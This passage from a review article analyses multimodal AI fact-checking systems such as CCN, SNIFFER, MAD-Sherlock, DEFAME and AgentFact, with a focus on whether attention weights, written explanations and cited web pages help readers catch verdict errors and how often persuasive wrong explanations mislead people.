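The first study could have partly answered this. CCN was wrong on 20 of the 100 pairs, and the average worker was wrong on 19. If their mistakes were unrelated, the average worker would have judged about 16 of CCN's 20 errors correctly. If they were wrong on nearly the same pairs, the worker would have judged as few as one correctly. The paper doesn't report the overlap, but it does report that workers found 12.3% of the pairs hard to verify and that CCN struggled with those too, so the mistakes overlapped to some extent. Poor evidence makes the system's errors both more likely and harder for a reader to catch.

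People may know when they need help. In the study by Luo and colleagues, workers who said a search engine would make them more confident were right 58.9% of the time, compared with 76.0% for those who said it wouldn't. If readers of a fact-checking system can similarly sense when they are uncertain, they could focus on the pairs they are least sure about. But these workers were doubting their own judgments, which may be easier than doubting a system's verdict.

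### A visible error and a hidden one

Abdelnabi and colleagues show one genuine image-caption pair that CCN labelled "falsified". Its caption asks how young readers can persuade their parents to buy them a PlayStation 3. The retrieved entities include PlayStation 3, the rival Wii console, several Grand Theft Auto games and the company that makes them. The retrieved captions concern a Dutch court order on imports of the console, the death of a man named Hall connected with the games company, and a baseball team that decided to accept Bitcoin. The retrieved images vary, and none resembles the photograph.

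The evidence reveals a problem that readers could not see from the verdict alone. None of it indicates that the photograph shows something else, and the item about baseball is unrelated to the claim. CCN appears to have treated a lack of support as a contradiction, as the similarity rule would also have done. It had no label for "not enough evidence", and softmax had to give some item in each memory the highest weight, even if none was relevant.

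Seeing the error doesn't tell the reader the right answer, however, because the evidence doesn't show that the pair is genuine either.

The supplement contains an error of the opposite kind. CCN wrongly accepted a false pair that combined a caption about the band One Direction with a photograph of the people it mentions. The real photograph for that caption showed the band performing on a stage, but the caption did not make this clear. The retrieved text also mentioned One Direction, and the retrieved images showed the same people. Workers in the first study had marked the pair as hard to verify. The evidence looks relevant and agrees with the verdict, so checking every item would probably make a reader more confident in the wrong verdict.

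### Whether attention weights explain a verdict

CCN's highlights are useful for finding evidence, but they may not show the reasons for its decisions. Abdelnabi and colleagues write that attention lets people inspect which items were "most relevant to the decision", a claim that was already disputed when they built CCN.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a decision, they should agree with other measures of importance, such as how much the output changes when a researcher deletes a word. They also argued that shifting the weight to different words should then change the output. They tested both predictions on programs that classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of these programs read a text in both directions, so the internal vector for each word also carries information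 about the words around it.

Neither expectation held reliably. On film reviews, the weights agreed only moderately with a measure of how sensitive the output was to each word, scoring about 0.37 on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Jain and Wallace then searched for very different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. In one negative review, the program had given a high weight to "waste", which looks like a sensible reason for the prediction. Moving the weight to "was" produced the same prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words can't both be responsible for it.

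Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on agreement but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand in a finished program, one text at a time. The program had learned its weights together with all its other settings and might never produce the altered ones itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers one possible explanation, and that the existence of another doesn't make it false.

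Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole new programs to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. This was possible, but on most of the texts the weights could not move as far as Jain and Wallace's method had suggested. They then gave the weights to a simpler program that looks at each word separately. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with the weights trained to be different. The original weights had evidently captured something about which words mattered. But on some datasets the original program did almost as well with equal weights, so attention there can hardly explain the output.

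Much of the disagreement is over what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one. They think attention can still provide plausible explanations, but agree that alternative weights should make researchers cautious about claiming faithful ones. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends that anyone who wants faithful importance scores use methods designed to produce them instead of attention. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, considered the debate unlikely to end soon.

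Jain and Wallace's criticism applies less to CCN than to most of the programs they criticised. They suspected that the problem came from mixing words together before attention scored them. When they used a simpler design that processed each word separately, agreement on film reviews rose from about 0.37 to about 0.65. CCN also processes each retrieved item separately, so a weight on the Kobani caption refers to that caption alone. But the weights still pass through the second set of vectors and a classifier that combines five components, so they may be a poor guide to what decided a particular verdict.

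Researchers could use the deletion test described earlier to compare how much the probability of "falsified" changes when they delete the highest-weighted item and when they delete a low-weighted one. They could also make all the weights equal, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did, to see whether CCN needs its attention mechanism at all. Abdelnabi and colleagues showed that CCN as a whole uses captions and images by removing whole types of evidence, but they report neither of these tests. The simple averaging method that scored 70.6% is not a substitute, because it also lacked several other parts of CCN.

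The ranking study shows that items with high weights helped people judge the pairs better than items with low weights did, so the ranking is useful. It doesn't show that those items produced CCN's verdicts. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), van Dort and Heuss found that a language model chose its citations by shallow rules and produced its answer by a separate process.

The study also doesn't establish how good the ranking is, because it compared the top of CCN's list only with the bottom. The search engine's own order or a plain ranking by similarity might have helped people just as much. Even faithful weights may not help readers. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied only tasks where attention agreed well with other measures of importance, and still concluded from experiments with people that it did not work as an explanation. However, they tested whether attention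 increased trust and reliance, while the CCN study measured accuracy.

For error correction, the most important missing figure is the ranking's performance when CCN was wrong. The 86.2% covers all 100 pairs. If CCN was about as accurate on them as on the full test set, its verdict was right on roughly 85, and the whole benefit of the ranking could have come from those. On the other 15 or so, the process that led CCN to a wrong verdict also chose which evidence to put first.

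## Written explanations tested on readers in SNIFFER and MAD-Sherlock

CCN ranks its evidence but leaves readers to work out what it implies. SNIFFER and MAD-Sherlock use multimodal models to explain the implications in writing, and both papers test whether reading these explanations changes people's judgments. Both systems use models from 2023 and 2024 that newer ones have surpassed, so their accuracy scores are out of date. The reader tests remain more relevant because they measure how people respond to fluent explanations, which newer models also write.

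### How SNIFFER writes an explanation

Qi, Yan and colleagues (2024) built *SNIFFER* from InstructBLIP, a general-purpose multimodal model. InstructBLIP has a component that processes the photograph, a language model that writes the answer, and a small network that connects the two. They retrained only the connecting network, first on names and then on the task itself.

SNIFFER learned names from roughly 368,000 captioned news photographs. Before this training, the model used a general word such as "man" or "woman" 73% of the time when it described people, which doesn't help detect a caption that names the wrong politician.

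Teaching SNIFFER to explain a mismatch was harder, because NewsCLIPpings records which image-caption pairs are false but not what is wrong with them. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to write the missing explanations. They gave it the false caption, the photograph's original caption and a short description of the photograph, and had it name the single most likely inconsistency, such as the person, place or event. This produced 35,536 explanations for false pairs. The researchers added an equal number of genuine pairs, each with the same sentence saying that the image is used correctly.

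The finished system judges a pair in three steps.

1. The internal check compares the photograph with the caption, helped by a list of names that a Google service associates with the photograph.
2. The web check compares the caption with text from pages found by reverse image search, and decides whether that text supports the caption.
3. The language model receives both results along with the caption, and writes a verdict and an explanation.

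In one example, the caption describes the British politician Nick Clegg in Oldham with two party colleagues. SNIFFER's explanation gives two reasons for rejecting it, both of which a reader can check: the man in the photograph is the tennis player Tim Henman, and the pages where the photograph appears are about the funeral of another tennis player, Elena Baltacha.

The explanation is much less useful when the search fails. For a false image-caption pair about the pope arriving at a meeting in Ciudad Juárez, SNIFFER found no relevant pages. It answered only that the image was rightly used, which was wrong and gave the reader nothing to check.

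A verdict can also be right while its explanation is wrong. Qi and colleagues give the example of a photograph of Harry Thomas Jr. with a caption about someone else. InstructBLIP and a version of GPT-4 that accepts images both detected the mismatch, but each misidentified him as a third person. A reader who trusted either explanation would correctly reject the caption but still be wrong about who was in the picture.

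### A test with only false pairs

Qi and colleagues tested SNIFFER's explanations on readers using 20 out-of-context image-caption pairs drawn at random from NewsCLIPpings. Ten participants judged whether each pair was real or fake and rated their confidence, then did both again after reading SNIFFER's verdict and explanation.

Before reading the explanations, participants correctly called 69% of the items fake. After reading them, they changed 87% of their mistaken judgments to "fake". If every participant judged every item, that is about 54 of 62 mistaken judgments, and final accuracy would be about 96% as long as nobody abandoned a correct answer. The explanations also raised participants' confidence in 42% of their initially correct judgments.

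This shows that SNIFFER's output can be persuasive, but not that it helps people tell true from false. Every pair was false, so a participant who always answered "fake" would have scored 100%. A program that called every pair fake and gave a fluent reason might have done as well as SNIFFER.

Persuasion is the share of people who disagree with a verdict and then switch to it. Discernment can be measured as a difference between two such shares:

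discernment = share who switch to right verdicts − share who switch to wrong verdicts

Suppose one system persuades 87% of the readers who disagree with it, whether it is right or wrong. Its discernment, the difference between those two rates, is zero. Another system persuades 60% when it is right and 10% when it is wrong, so its discernment is 50 points. The first would score higher in a test like SNIFFER's, although the second is far better at letting people catch its errors.

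Measuring overreliance also requires cases where the system's verdict is wrong. The reader test used only false pairs, so it couldn't include false alarms, which SNIFFER raised on about 8% of the genuine pairs in its main test. SNIFFER may have passed some of the 20 false pairs as real, but Qi and colleagues don't report separate results for any such cases.

Participants could also have reached the 87% correction rate, or close to it, by copying every verdict. SNIFFER correctly labelled 86.9% of false pairs in its main test, so copying would produce about this result if SNIFFER did about as well on these 20 and participants' mistakes were spread evenly over them. Careful reading could have produced the same number, and the test can't distinguish the two explanations.

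Participants may have been unusually suspicious from the start. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that people label news as fake more often when annotating data than when scrolling through social media. They describe the initial 69% as in line with Luo and colleagues' results, but the matching figure in that study is the share of false pairs that at least one of five workers recognised. Individual judgments in that study were correct 35% of the time.

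### How MAD-Sherlock turns web pages into a debate

Lakara, Channing and colleagues (2025) describe MAD-Sherlock, a system they first released in 2024. It needs no training of its own and uses the full text of web pages, whereas SNIFFER relies mostly on short texts such as titles.

MAD-Sherlock runs a reverse image search through Microsoft's Bing and keeps the top three pages on which the photograph appears. A language model briefly summarizes their text. Two or more copies of a multimodal model then receive the summary, photograph and caption, and each independently writes a verdict with reasons. Their instructions state that the photograph is unaltered and direct them to look for details such as watermarks, flags, landmarks and dates.

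Next, each copy receives another's answer and has to say whether it agrees. If it disagrees, it must identify the mistake, such as confusion about the place or time. The instructions forbid agreement without a reason. The debate ends when the copies agree or after three rounds, and the system outputs a final verdict and explanation. Lakara and colleagues also tried having a separate model judge the debate, but this scored lowest of the setups they compared. They suspect that having to defend fixed positions confused the models.

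The version of MAD-Sherlock tested on readers used GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI. Its explanations are detailed but two steps removed from the web pages, because one model summarises the pages and others then debate the summary. If the summary omits a date or attaches a name to the wrong event, the final explanation may repeat the error with no sign that anything is wrong.

### What happened to readers' accuracy

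Thirty volunteers took part in the test, including BBC journalists and students and professors from the University of Oxford. Each judged ten pairs from NewsCLIPpings, five true and five false, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. After each pair they read MAD-Sherlock's explanation and could revise both answers. They could not look anything up online.

| Group | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with explanation | Confidence alone | Confidence with explanation |
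|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 70.0% | 82.2% | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Academics | 60.7% | 79.3% | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Others | 56.7% | 71.7% | 3.9 | 5.8 |

Across all participants, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 76.7%. MAD-Sherlock was right on eight of the ten pairs (80%), so the average participant did worse than someone who accepted its every verdict. The test as a whole therefore did not show complementary performance.

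The journalists scored above 80%, so they must have rejected some wrong verdicts. But their margin was only about a fifth of a pair per person, which could easily be chance with 30 people split into three groups.

Participants' confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. After reading the explanations, those who were neither journalists nor academics were the least accurate group but slightly more confident than the journalists. Lakara and colleagues also report that some people who started with a wrong answer became more confident in it after reading an explanation that supported it.

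Neither this test nor SNIFFER's included a group that saw the verdict without an explanation, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped. Some of the improvement might have come from the verdict alone, or from taking a second look at the pair. Lakara and colleagues also asked participants to set aside their opinions of AI and consider its output objectively, which may have made them more receptive than ordinary readers.

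### The two pairs MAD-Sherlock got wrong

MAD-Sherlock's test does include wrong verdicts, one of each kind, and the paper's appendix describes what happened.

In one case, the system argued that a false pair was genuine, and six participants switched from the correct answer to the wrong one. The paper reports this as 5% of participants, but six out of 30 is 20%.

In the other case, the pair was genuine but the system's explanation described it as misinformation. Half of the participants (15 people) switched from the right answer to the wrong one, and another four kept their right answer but became less confident. Lakara and colleagues consider false alarms the more worrying error for this kind of system.

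Of the 60 judgments on these two pairs, 21 went from right to wrong. The overreliance rate was therefore at least 35%, and probably much higher, because it also counts people who started out wrong and stayed wrong. The appendix doesn't give the number of people who did.

An estimate is possible from the overall figures. Participants gave about 181 right answers out of 300 before reading the explanations and about 230 afterwards, a net gain of 49. If they lost 21 on the two wrong verdicts, they must have gained about 70 on the eight right ones. Suppose that they had started out right on 60% of the judgments for the two problem pairs, as they did across the whole test, and that nobody moved away from a verdict they already agreed with. Then:

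- when the verdict was right, about 70 of 95 mistaken judgments switched to it, or 74%;
- when the verdict was wrong, 21 of 36 correct judgments switched to it, or 58%;
- discernment was about 16 points;
- the overreliance rate was about 75% and the underreliance rate about 10%.

These numbers depend heavily on how many judgments are assumed to have been right at first. If only 25 of the 60 had been right, the two switching rates would be nearly equal, and readers would have shown almost no discernment. But on any reasonable assumption, wrong explanations persuaded a large share of the people who had first judged correctly.

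Two pairs are too few to establish a general rate, and the difference between 15 people and six may reflect the particular photographs. The result still matters more than the rise in average accuracy, because people became more accurate on the eight pairs where MAD-Sherlock was right and much less accurate on the two where it was wrong. Later experiments measured overreliance with many more participants.

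The test also provides little evidence about speed. Participants took an average of 12 minutes and 57 seconds for all ten pairs. Lakara and colleagues project that the same work would take 30 to 45 minutes without AI, but they didn't time anyone working without it.

### Rating an explanation when the answer is known

Other researchers ask people to grade the explanations instead of using them. In *CMIE* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o first writes down why a photograph and caption might belong together. It then scores the titles of retrieved web pages by their relevance to that reason, and uses the scored titles to reach a verdict. Ten people rated explanations for 50 pairs from 1 to 5, and gave CMIE's higher ratings than those of GPT-4o used on its own or with unscored titles.

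The raters already knew whether each news item was true or false, and were told to give higher scores to more thorough and convincing explanations. Since they didn't have to decide whether an item was true, their ratings can't show whether an explanation would have helped them decide. They could also mark down an explanation for a wrong verdict, while an ordinary reader might have believed it. The raters also couldn't see how GPT-4o had reached its verdict, so a high score is not evidence that the explanation describes that process faithfully.

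### Whether the web pages produced the verdict

With GPT-4o, retrieving web pages raised MAD-Sherlock's accuracy only from 90.2% to 90.8%, even though its explanations draw on a summary of those pages. Lakara and colleagues measured this by switching off retrieval and leaving the debate in place.

The small change is the net result of two larger ones. With retrieval, precision, the share of misinformation warnings that were right, fell from 90.3% to 85.5%, while recall, the share of false pairs that the system caught, rose from 90.1% to 99.0%. In 1,000 pairs, half of them false, the system would catch about 495 false pairs instead of 450, but it would also wrongly flag about 84 genuine pairs instead of 48.

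The retrieved pages, then, mostly made MAD-Sherlock more likely to call a pair false. If only 50 of 1,000 pairs were false, as in the earlier calculations, retrieval would catch four or five more of them but add nearly 70 false alarms.

Adding web evidence changed SNIFFER's and GPT-4o's results in the same direction. The figures for genuine pairs in MAD-Sherlock's row can be calculated from its precision and recall.

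| System | False pairs caught, without and with web evidence | Genuine pairs accepted, without and with | Overall accuracy, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIFFER | 84.9%, 86.9% | 94.0%, 91.8% | 88.2%, 88.4% |
| MAD-Sherlock with GPT-4o | 90.1%, 99.0% | about 90%, about 83% | 90.2%, 90.8% |
| GPT-4o alone, tested by Li and colleagues | 76%, 86% | 89%, 83% | 83%, 85% |

SNIFFER's gain is too small to mean much. In a balanced test, its accuracy on false pairs and its accuracy on genuine pairs should average to its overall accuracy, but they are off by about one point, which is more than the gain. Qi and colleagues also note that fewer than 60% of the pairs had any web evidence.

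Li and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the shift. When GPT-4o receives page titles, it tends to compare the pair with the titles instead of checking whether the photograph and caption belong together. In one of their examples, the caption is about a school in Bristol that wants to keep playground games alive, and the titles are about the Commonwealth Games. GPT-4o called the pair fake because the two subjects were unrelated. The verdict was correct, but the same reasoning would label any genuine pair fake if the search returned irrelevant pages. CCN's mistake about the PlayStation caption looks much the same.

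MAD-Sherlock's figures limit how many verdicts the retrieved web pages can have changed. In 1,000 balanced pairs, the system would make about 98 errors without retrieval and about 90 with it. Because there are only two labels, any verdict that differs between the two versions must be wrong in one of them. At most about 190 verdicts would therefore differ, even if the versions had no errors in common, and at least four in five would be the same without retrieval.

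This is the deletion test described earlier, applied to all the evidence at once. The result means that an explanation can cite a web page in support of a verdict the model would have given anyway, and a reader can't tell when this has happened. An unchanged verdict still doesn't prove that the evidence played no part.

The retrieved pages helped a weaker model more. With LLaVA, an openly available multimodal model, retrieval raised the debate's accuracy from 77.1% to 86.2%. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, as precision rose from 68.4% to 82.6%. Lakara and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to GPT-4o's broader world knowledge. Some of the stories in NewsCLIPpings are more than a decade old, and GPT-4o may have learned about them, or even seen the original captions, during training. It could not have learned about a photograph taken yesterday, so retrieved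 pages may matter much more for breaking news than these results on old news suggest.

The extra false alarms, in which the pages probably turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, matter most for readers. A reader who could open the pages might see that they had nothing to do with the caption. Participants in MAD-Sherlock's test had only the written explanation, and when it raised a false alarm, half of them abandoned the right answer.

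## Reports that cite their sources in DEFAME and RW-Post

Two other systems, DEFAME and AgentFact (released with a dataset called RW-Post), write reports that link their statements to web pages, so readers can check the sources. But a linked page may not support the sentence that cites it, and even if it does, it may not have influenced the verdict.

### MOCHEG's single pass

An earlier paper, *End-to-End Multimodal Fact-Checking and Explanation Generation* (Yao, Shah and colleagues, 2022), combined searching for evidence, judging claims and explaining the verdicts. It introduced MOCHEG, a dataset of 15,601 claims that journalists at the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes had judged. The dataset includes the evidence the journalists used and the paragraphs in which they summarized their rulings. The claims are text only, but the evidence includes images.

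Yao and colleagues also built a system that searches a fixed collection for the sentences and images closest in meaning to a claim, then labels the claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". A language model then writes an explanation from the claim, the label and the text evidence.

The system searched only once, and searching by similarity tends to miss contradictions. One claim was that a bill in the US Congress would fund COVID-19 testing but make the funded organisations turn away unvaccinated people. The search found a sentence about the funding but missed one stating that nothing in the bill made testing or quarantine mandatory. When the search returned five sentences per claim, it found about 20% of the text evidence the journalists had used. The language model wrote the explanation to fit the label it was given, so the explanation couldn't correct a bad verdict.

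The system labelled 44% of the test claims correctly with the evidence it retrieved, compared with 40% without any evidence. The same evidence helped people far more. In a sample of 50 claims, two annotators both gave the right label on 20% without evidence and on 62% with it.

*Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) still uses MOCHEG as its main test set. But *MEVER* (2026) points out that the original researchers used different subsets of the data for the three steps, and only half the claims for explanations. The published scores therefore don't measure one continuous run from search to explanation.

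### One claim through DEFAME's six stages

*DEFAME* (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single pass with a loop. Its main version uses GPT-4o with no extra training. The model keeps adding to one document, and each new prompt includes everything in the document so far.

One of their examples is a photograph of a man in a basket. According to its caption, bars in 1960s Istanbul employed "basket men" to carry home customers too drunk to stand.

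1. **Plan.** The model chooses from four tools: web search, image search, reverse image search and a program that estimates the country where a photograph was taken. Its instructions are to propose as few actions as possible. Here it chose the location program and two searches for "basket man Istanbul 1960s Turkey", one for web pages and one for images. It did not choose reverse image search.
2. **Search.** Each search returns up to three pages, and DEFAME downloads their text and images. The location program gave Turkey a probability of 26%, Albania 22% and Bulgaria 18%.
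3. **Summarise.** The model condenses each result, keeps relevant images and drops results that contain nothing useful. From the image search it kept a similar picture "without additional context" and a source labelled "Paintvine History in Memes". The report contains nothing from the web search.
4. **Analyse.** The model reasons in writing about the claim and has to say what information is missing. It concluded that basket men had existed and that Turkey was a likely location, but that it could not confirm the man was drunk.
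5. **Give a verdict.** The model picks a label. If it picks "not enough information", DEFAME returns to planning, for up to three rounds in total. Here it picked "supported" in the first round, which was correct.
6. **Justify.** The model writes a one-paragraph summary with links, for readers who won't read the whole report.

The finished report contains the photograph, the tools used, the summarised evidence with any images, the analysis, the verdict and the justification. It resembles the search log that fact-checkers asked for in the interviews described earlier.

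In this case, the verdict was right, but the full report shows how weak the support was. The location estimate barely favoured Turkey over Albania, and the only source for the custom was apparently a collection of history memes. The closing paragraph describes this evidence as "historical context and similar images", so someone who read only that paragraph might think the evidence was solid. DEFAME doesn't rate its sources, but relies on finding several of them and on the search engine's own checks.

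The order of the stages also matters for faithfulness. The model writes the justification, the paragraph most people will read, after choosing the verdict, so the justification can't have influenced the verdict. The analysis comes before the verdict and could have influenced it, but when Braun and colleagues removed the analysis stage, accuracy on one set of image-text claims hardly changed, falling from 83.9% to 83.8%.

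### When the searches changed the verdict

DEFAME set records on three existing datasets when it came out. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4o, but the comparison of GPT-4o with and without DEFAME's searches is still informative.

| Test set | Best earlier system | GPT-4o alone | DEFAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC (text claims) | 65.6% | 62.1% | 70.5% |
| MOCHEG (text claims) | 48.6% | 53.7% | 59.2% |
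| VERITE (image-text claims) | 58.0% | 78.7% | 83.9% |
| ClaimReview2024+ (text and image-text claims) | none | 35.2% | 69.7% |

Claims in the first three sets date from before October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ended, so that data may include the published fact-checks. Braun and colleagues built ClaimReview2024+ from 300 claims that fact-checkers reviewed after that date. DEFAME beat GPT-4o alone by between five and nine points on the older claims and by more than 34 points on the newer ones. This supports the earlier suspicion that MAD-Sherlock's web pages made little difference because the stories were already in GPT-4o's training data.

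DEFAME and GPT-4o alone must have given different verdicts on at least 34% of the 300 newer claims, or about 100 claims. GPT-4o often answered "not enough information", which is sensible for a model that can't search, but this counted as the right verdict for only 21 of the 300 claims.

Different tools mattered for different claims. Without web search, accuracy on MOCHEG fell to 42.0%. Without reverse image search, accuracy on VERITE fell to 73.7%, below GPT-4o's score with no evidence. Searching for the wrong things can apparently be worse than not searching. In the basket example, the model skipped the tool most likely to find the photograph's source.

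### How people rated DEFAME's reports

Braun and colleagues first compared DEFAME's justifications with the journalists' paragraphs in MOCHEG, using automatic scores of how similar the wording was. Showing the model a single example of the expected style raised one score from 18.7 to 25.4, higher than the scores of systems trained on those paragraphs. The researchers concluded that this gain was more a sign of the scores' weakness than of better explanations.

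They then asked people with university degrees to rate reports on 36 claims. Participants scored the reports from 1 to 5 for coherence, meaning that a report had no gaps or contradictions, and completeness, meaning that it gave enough evidence to reach the verdict. Of the 185 ratings, 154 were for DEFAME's reports and 31 were for reports by GPT-4o reasoning without a search, which were formatted similarly to disguise the difference.

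DEFAME's reports scored significantly higher than GPT-4o's for completeness, which was almost inevitable because GPT-4o's reports contained no retrieved evidence. The two did not differ significantly in coherence. This result is more useful because it suggests that readers can't tell from a report's fluency whether it is based on research. For a photograph of a police officer with his boot on a protester's shoulder at the 2010 G20 summit in Toronto, both reports gave the verdict "supported". DEFAME's report linked to the *Toronto Star* and other pages that carried the image. The justification in GPT-4o's report was that the picture "accurately reflects" the tense atmosphere of the protests, which would apply equally to a photograph from another protest.

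The participants did not have to find wrong verdicts, and Braun and colleagues don't report separate ratings for those verdicts. Their review of 20 apparent mistakes on VERITE is better evidence that links help people correct errors. In three cases, the dataset was wrong. One caption described a crowd at the "Area 51 Raid", a gathering in September 2019, and the dataset labelled the photograph out of context. DEFAME had found the photograph in coverage by CBS News and others, and the researchers used those pages to conclude that the label was wrong.

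### Numbered evidence in RW-Post

*RW-Post* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) ties each point in the reasoning to numbered evidence, whereas a link at the end of a paragraph may leave the reader unsure which statements it supports.

The RW-Post dataset pairs claims that Snopes has checked with the social media posts in which they appeared. The researchers collected 13,000 Snopes articles and kept those in which the image mattered to the claim. GPT-4o extracted the post, the key points of the fact-checker's reasoning and the evidence for each point. The main dataset has 1,520 claims labelled true, false or unproven. In a check of 100 articles, GPT-4o correctly identified 76% of the links to original posts.

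Each evidence item has three parts: a number, a short description and a web address. The first version of the paper, by Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), gives the structure as a set of pairs,

(*k*₁, *E*₁), (*k*₂, *E*₂), …,

where *k*₁ is a key point and *E*₁ is the group of evidence items that support it. If a reader doubts one key point, they need to open only the pages in its group.

For example, one post claimed that a photograph showed 26 corrupt politicians shortly before their execution in China. The key point in the reasoning taken from Snopes is that the picture shows a sentencing rally in Wenzhou in 2004. The reasoning cites item 1, which links to the original caption at the photo agency Getty Images. That caption identifies the people as convicted criminals.

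### AgentFact's five agents

AgentFact produces reports in this format from its own web searches. It divides the work among five agents, each a language model with its own instructions and, in some cases, tools.

- The planning agent lists up to three statements from the post to verify and up to three other things to look up.
- The text agent writes search queries, condenses the results and labels each source reliable, unreliable, satire or unsure.
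- The image agent runs a reverse image search and sorts the results into near-copies, other pictures of the same event and unrelated pictures. It also looks for tampering, AI-generated imagery and misleading captions.
- The reasoning agent follows the plan and selects the evidence that is useful at each step. It then reconsiders the claim using all the selected evidence, and assigns a label and a confidence score from 1 to 5.
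- The explanation agent writes the final report and cites the evidence by number.

In the first version, AgentFact stops searching when it has a label other than "unproven" with confidence above 4, or after 12 reasoning steps. If it runs out of things to look up before then, the planning agent writes a new plan.

The interviewed fact-checkers had asked for the source labels, but a language model assigns them, and Xu and colleagues don't test how much the labels help.

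When both systems used GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper relative of GPT-4o, AgentFact labelled 57.8% of the RW-Post claims correctly and DEFAME 46.5%. Removing agents from an earlier version of AgentFact showed which ones mattered most.

| Version of AgentFact | Accuracy on RW-Post |
|---|---|
| All agents | 57.0% |
| Without the selection of useful evidence | 54.1% |
| Without the image agent | 53.4% |
| Without the planning agent | 52.7% |
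| Without the text agent | 37.3% |

A more detailed report doesn't necessarily come with a more accurate verdict. On 1,000 NewsCLIPpings pairs, AgentFact scored 59.7% and DEFAME scored 60.8%, while guessing would score about 50%. SNIFFER, which was trained on that dataset, scored 86.5%.

### Whether the cited page exists and supports the sentence

A link can be tested for three separate things: whether the page exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and whether it influenced the verdict.

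It is easiest to check that a cited source exists. Both systems retrieve real pages, and a simple program could confirm that every citation number in an AgentFact report matches an item that the search returned. But the instructions for AgentFact's reasoning agent also let it add evidence from its own knowledge, with a source and a link. This evidence doesn't come from a search, and language models can invent references. DEFAME's instructions limit the model to the recorded evidence and common sense. Neither paper reports how many links were dead or invented.

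To assess support, Xu and colleagues had three annotators rate reports on 40 claims for faults in the reasoning, the use of evidence and the justification of the label. A rating *r* of 0 meant no fault, 1 a mild fault and 2 a severe one. The published scores are averages of 1 − *r*/2, so a report with no faults scores 1.

These scores limit how common faults could have been. AgentFact's evidence score of 0.946 corresponds to an average rating of 0.108, so about 11% of the ratings recorded a fault if all the faults were mild, or about 5% if they were all severe.

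| What annotators rated | Reference reports based on Snopes | AgentFact | AgentFact ratings that recorded a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of evidence | 1.000 | 0.946 | 5–11% |
| Reasoning | 0.969 | 0.767 | 23–47% |
| Justification of the label | 0.937 | 0.758 | 24–48% |

AgentFact usually represented its evidence accurately but often drew conclusions that the evidence didn't support, so a reader who only checked each citation would miss many of the faults. The ratings apply to whole reports and don't give an error rate per citation. The guidelines required annotators to examine the listed evidence but did not mention opening the source pages.

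In one case, AgentFact cited correct information but reached the wrong verdict. The claim was that a photograph showed the singers Bono, Paul McCartney and Freddie Mercury performing together at the Live Aid concert in 1985. AgentFact cited one page saying that McCartney performed there and another saying that Bono's band did. The photograph was genuine, but AgentFact labelled the claim false because it had found no report of the three on stage together.

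DEFAME made a subtler mistake with a photograph that supposedly showed members of the Air Force Officers' Spouses' Club at a lunch on April 24. It found an article about a photograph of the club at that lunch and answered "supported". The article was real and agreed with the caption, but it was about a different photograph, and DEFAME had never compared the two. Its report refers to "the photo in question", so only a reader who opened the link and looked at the picture would notice the mismatch.

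### Whether the citation caused the verdict

Both papers measure the effect of evidence as a whole, but not of a single citation. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on the RW-Post claims with and without evidence from Snopes. The evidence raised accuracy from 30.6% to 84.5%, so it must have changed at least 53.9% of the verdicts. In MAD-Sherlock's test with GPT-4o, retrieval could have changed at most 19% of the verdicts.

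This is strong evidence that a model can base its verdicts on what it is given. But the evidence descriptions come from articles whose writers had already reached a verdict, so the descriptions may hint at the answer. AgentFact, which used the same model but had to find its own evidence, scored nearly 27 points lower.

Adding the image to the text and evidence lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 84.5% to 83.8%. A report can therefore display a photograph prominently even when the model made little use of it.

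AgentFact's report on the supposed execution photograph shows why it is hard to tell what led to a single verdict. It correctly labelled the claim false. Its first citation was a Getty search page titled "3,619 Death Row Inmate Stock Photos", and its second was a Human Rights Watch page about China's anti-corruption campaign that didn't mention the photograph. Neither shows that the claim is false. The image agent had also rated the picture "100% miscaptioned", which may have decided the verdict. Xu and colleagues found that the caption check often relied on superficial matches between texts and could treat advertisements as evidence.

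DEFAME has an advantage here because its full report contains the material the model was given when it chose the verdict. A reader can be fairly sure that a page missing from the report didn't influence the verdict, except through the model's training. But the report doesn't show which of the listed items influenced it.

With numbered evidence, researchers could easily run the deletion test described earlier by removing an item or a pair of items and repeating the final reasoning, without new searches. Neither paper reports running this test.

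### Pages that never reach the report

Even if every citation passed all three tests, the reader would see only what the system found and kept. DEFAME takes at most three pages per search and drops those the model labels irrelevant. In the basket example, the report lists a web search but no results from it, so the reader can't tell whether the search found nothing or the model discarded something useful.

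DEFAME also excludes Facebook, X, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit, because they restrict automated access. Many image-text claims circulate on these sites, and the original photograph or video may be there too.

Both systems exclude fact-checking sites because a test would be too easy if the system could look up the published answer. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* applies the same rule. A tool for the public would have no reason to exclude these sites, since an existing fact-check is often the most useful page for a reader.

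Both exclusions affected DEFAME's check of a photograph of fish and a net hanging from power lines, captioned as the result of a traffic accident involving a fishing boat in August 2020. Snopes had traced the picture to a news video on YouTube, but DEFAME excluded both sites. It searched in three rounds, and each time its report recorded "No new evidence found" and noted that the claim could be neither confirmed nor refuted. VERITE has no label for claims without enough evidence, and DEFAME gave the wrong verdict, "out of context".

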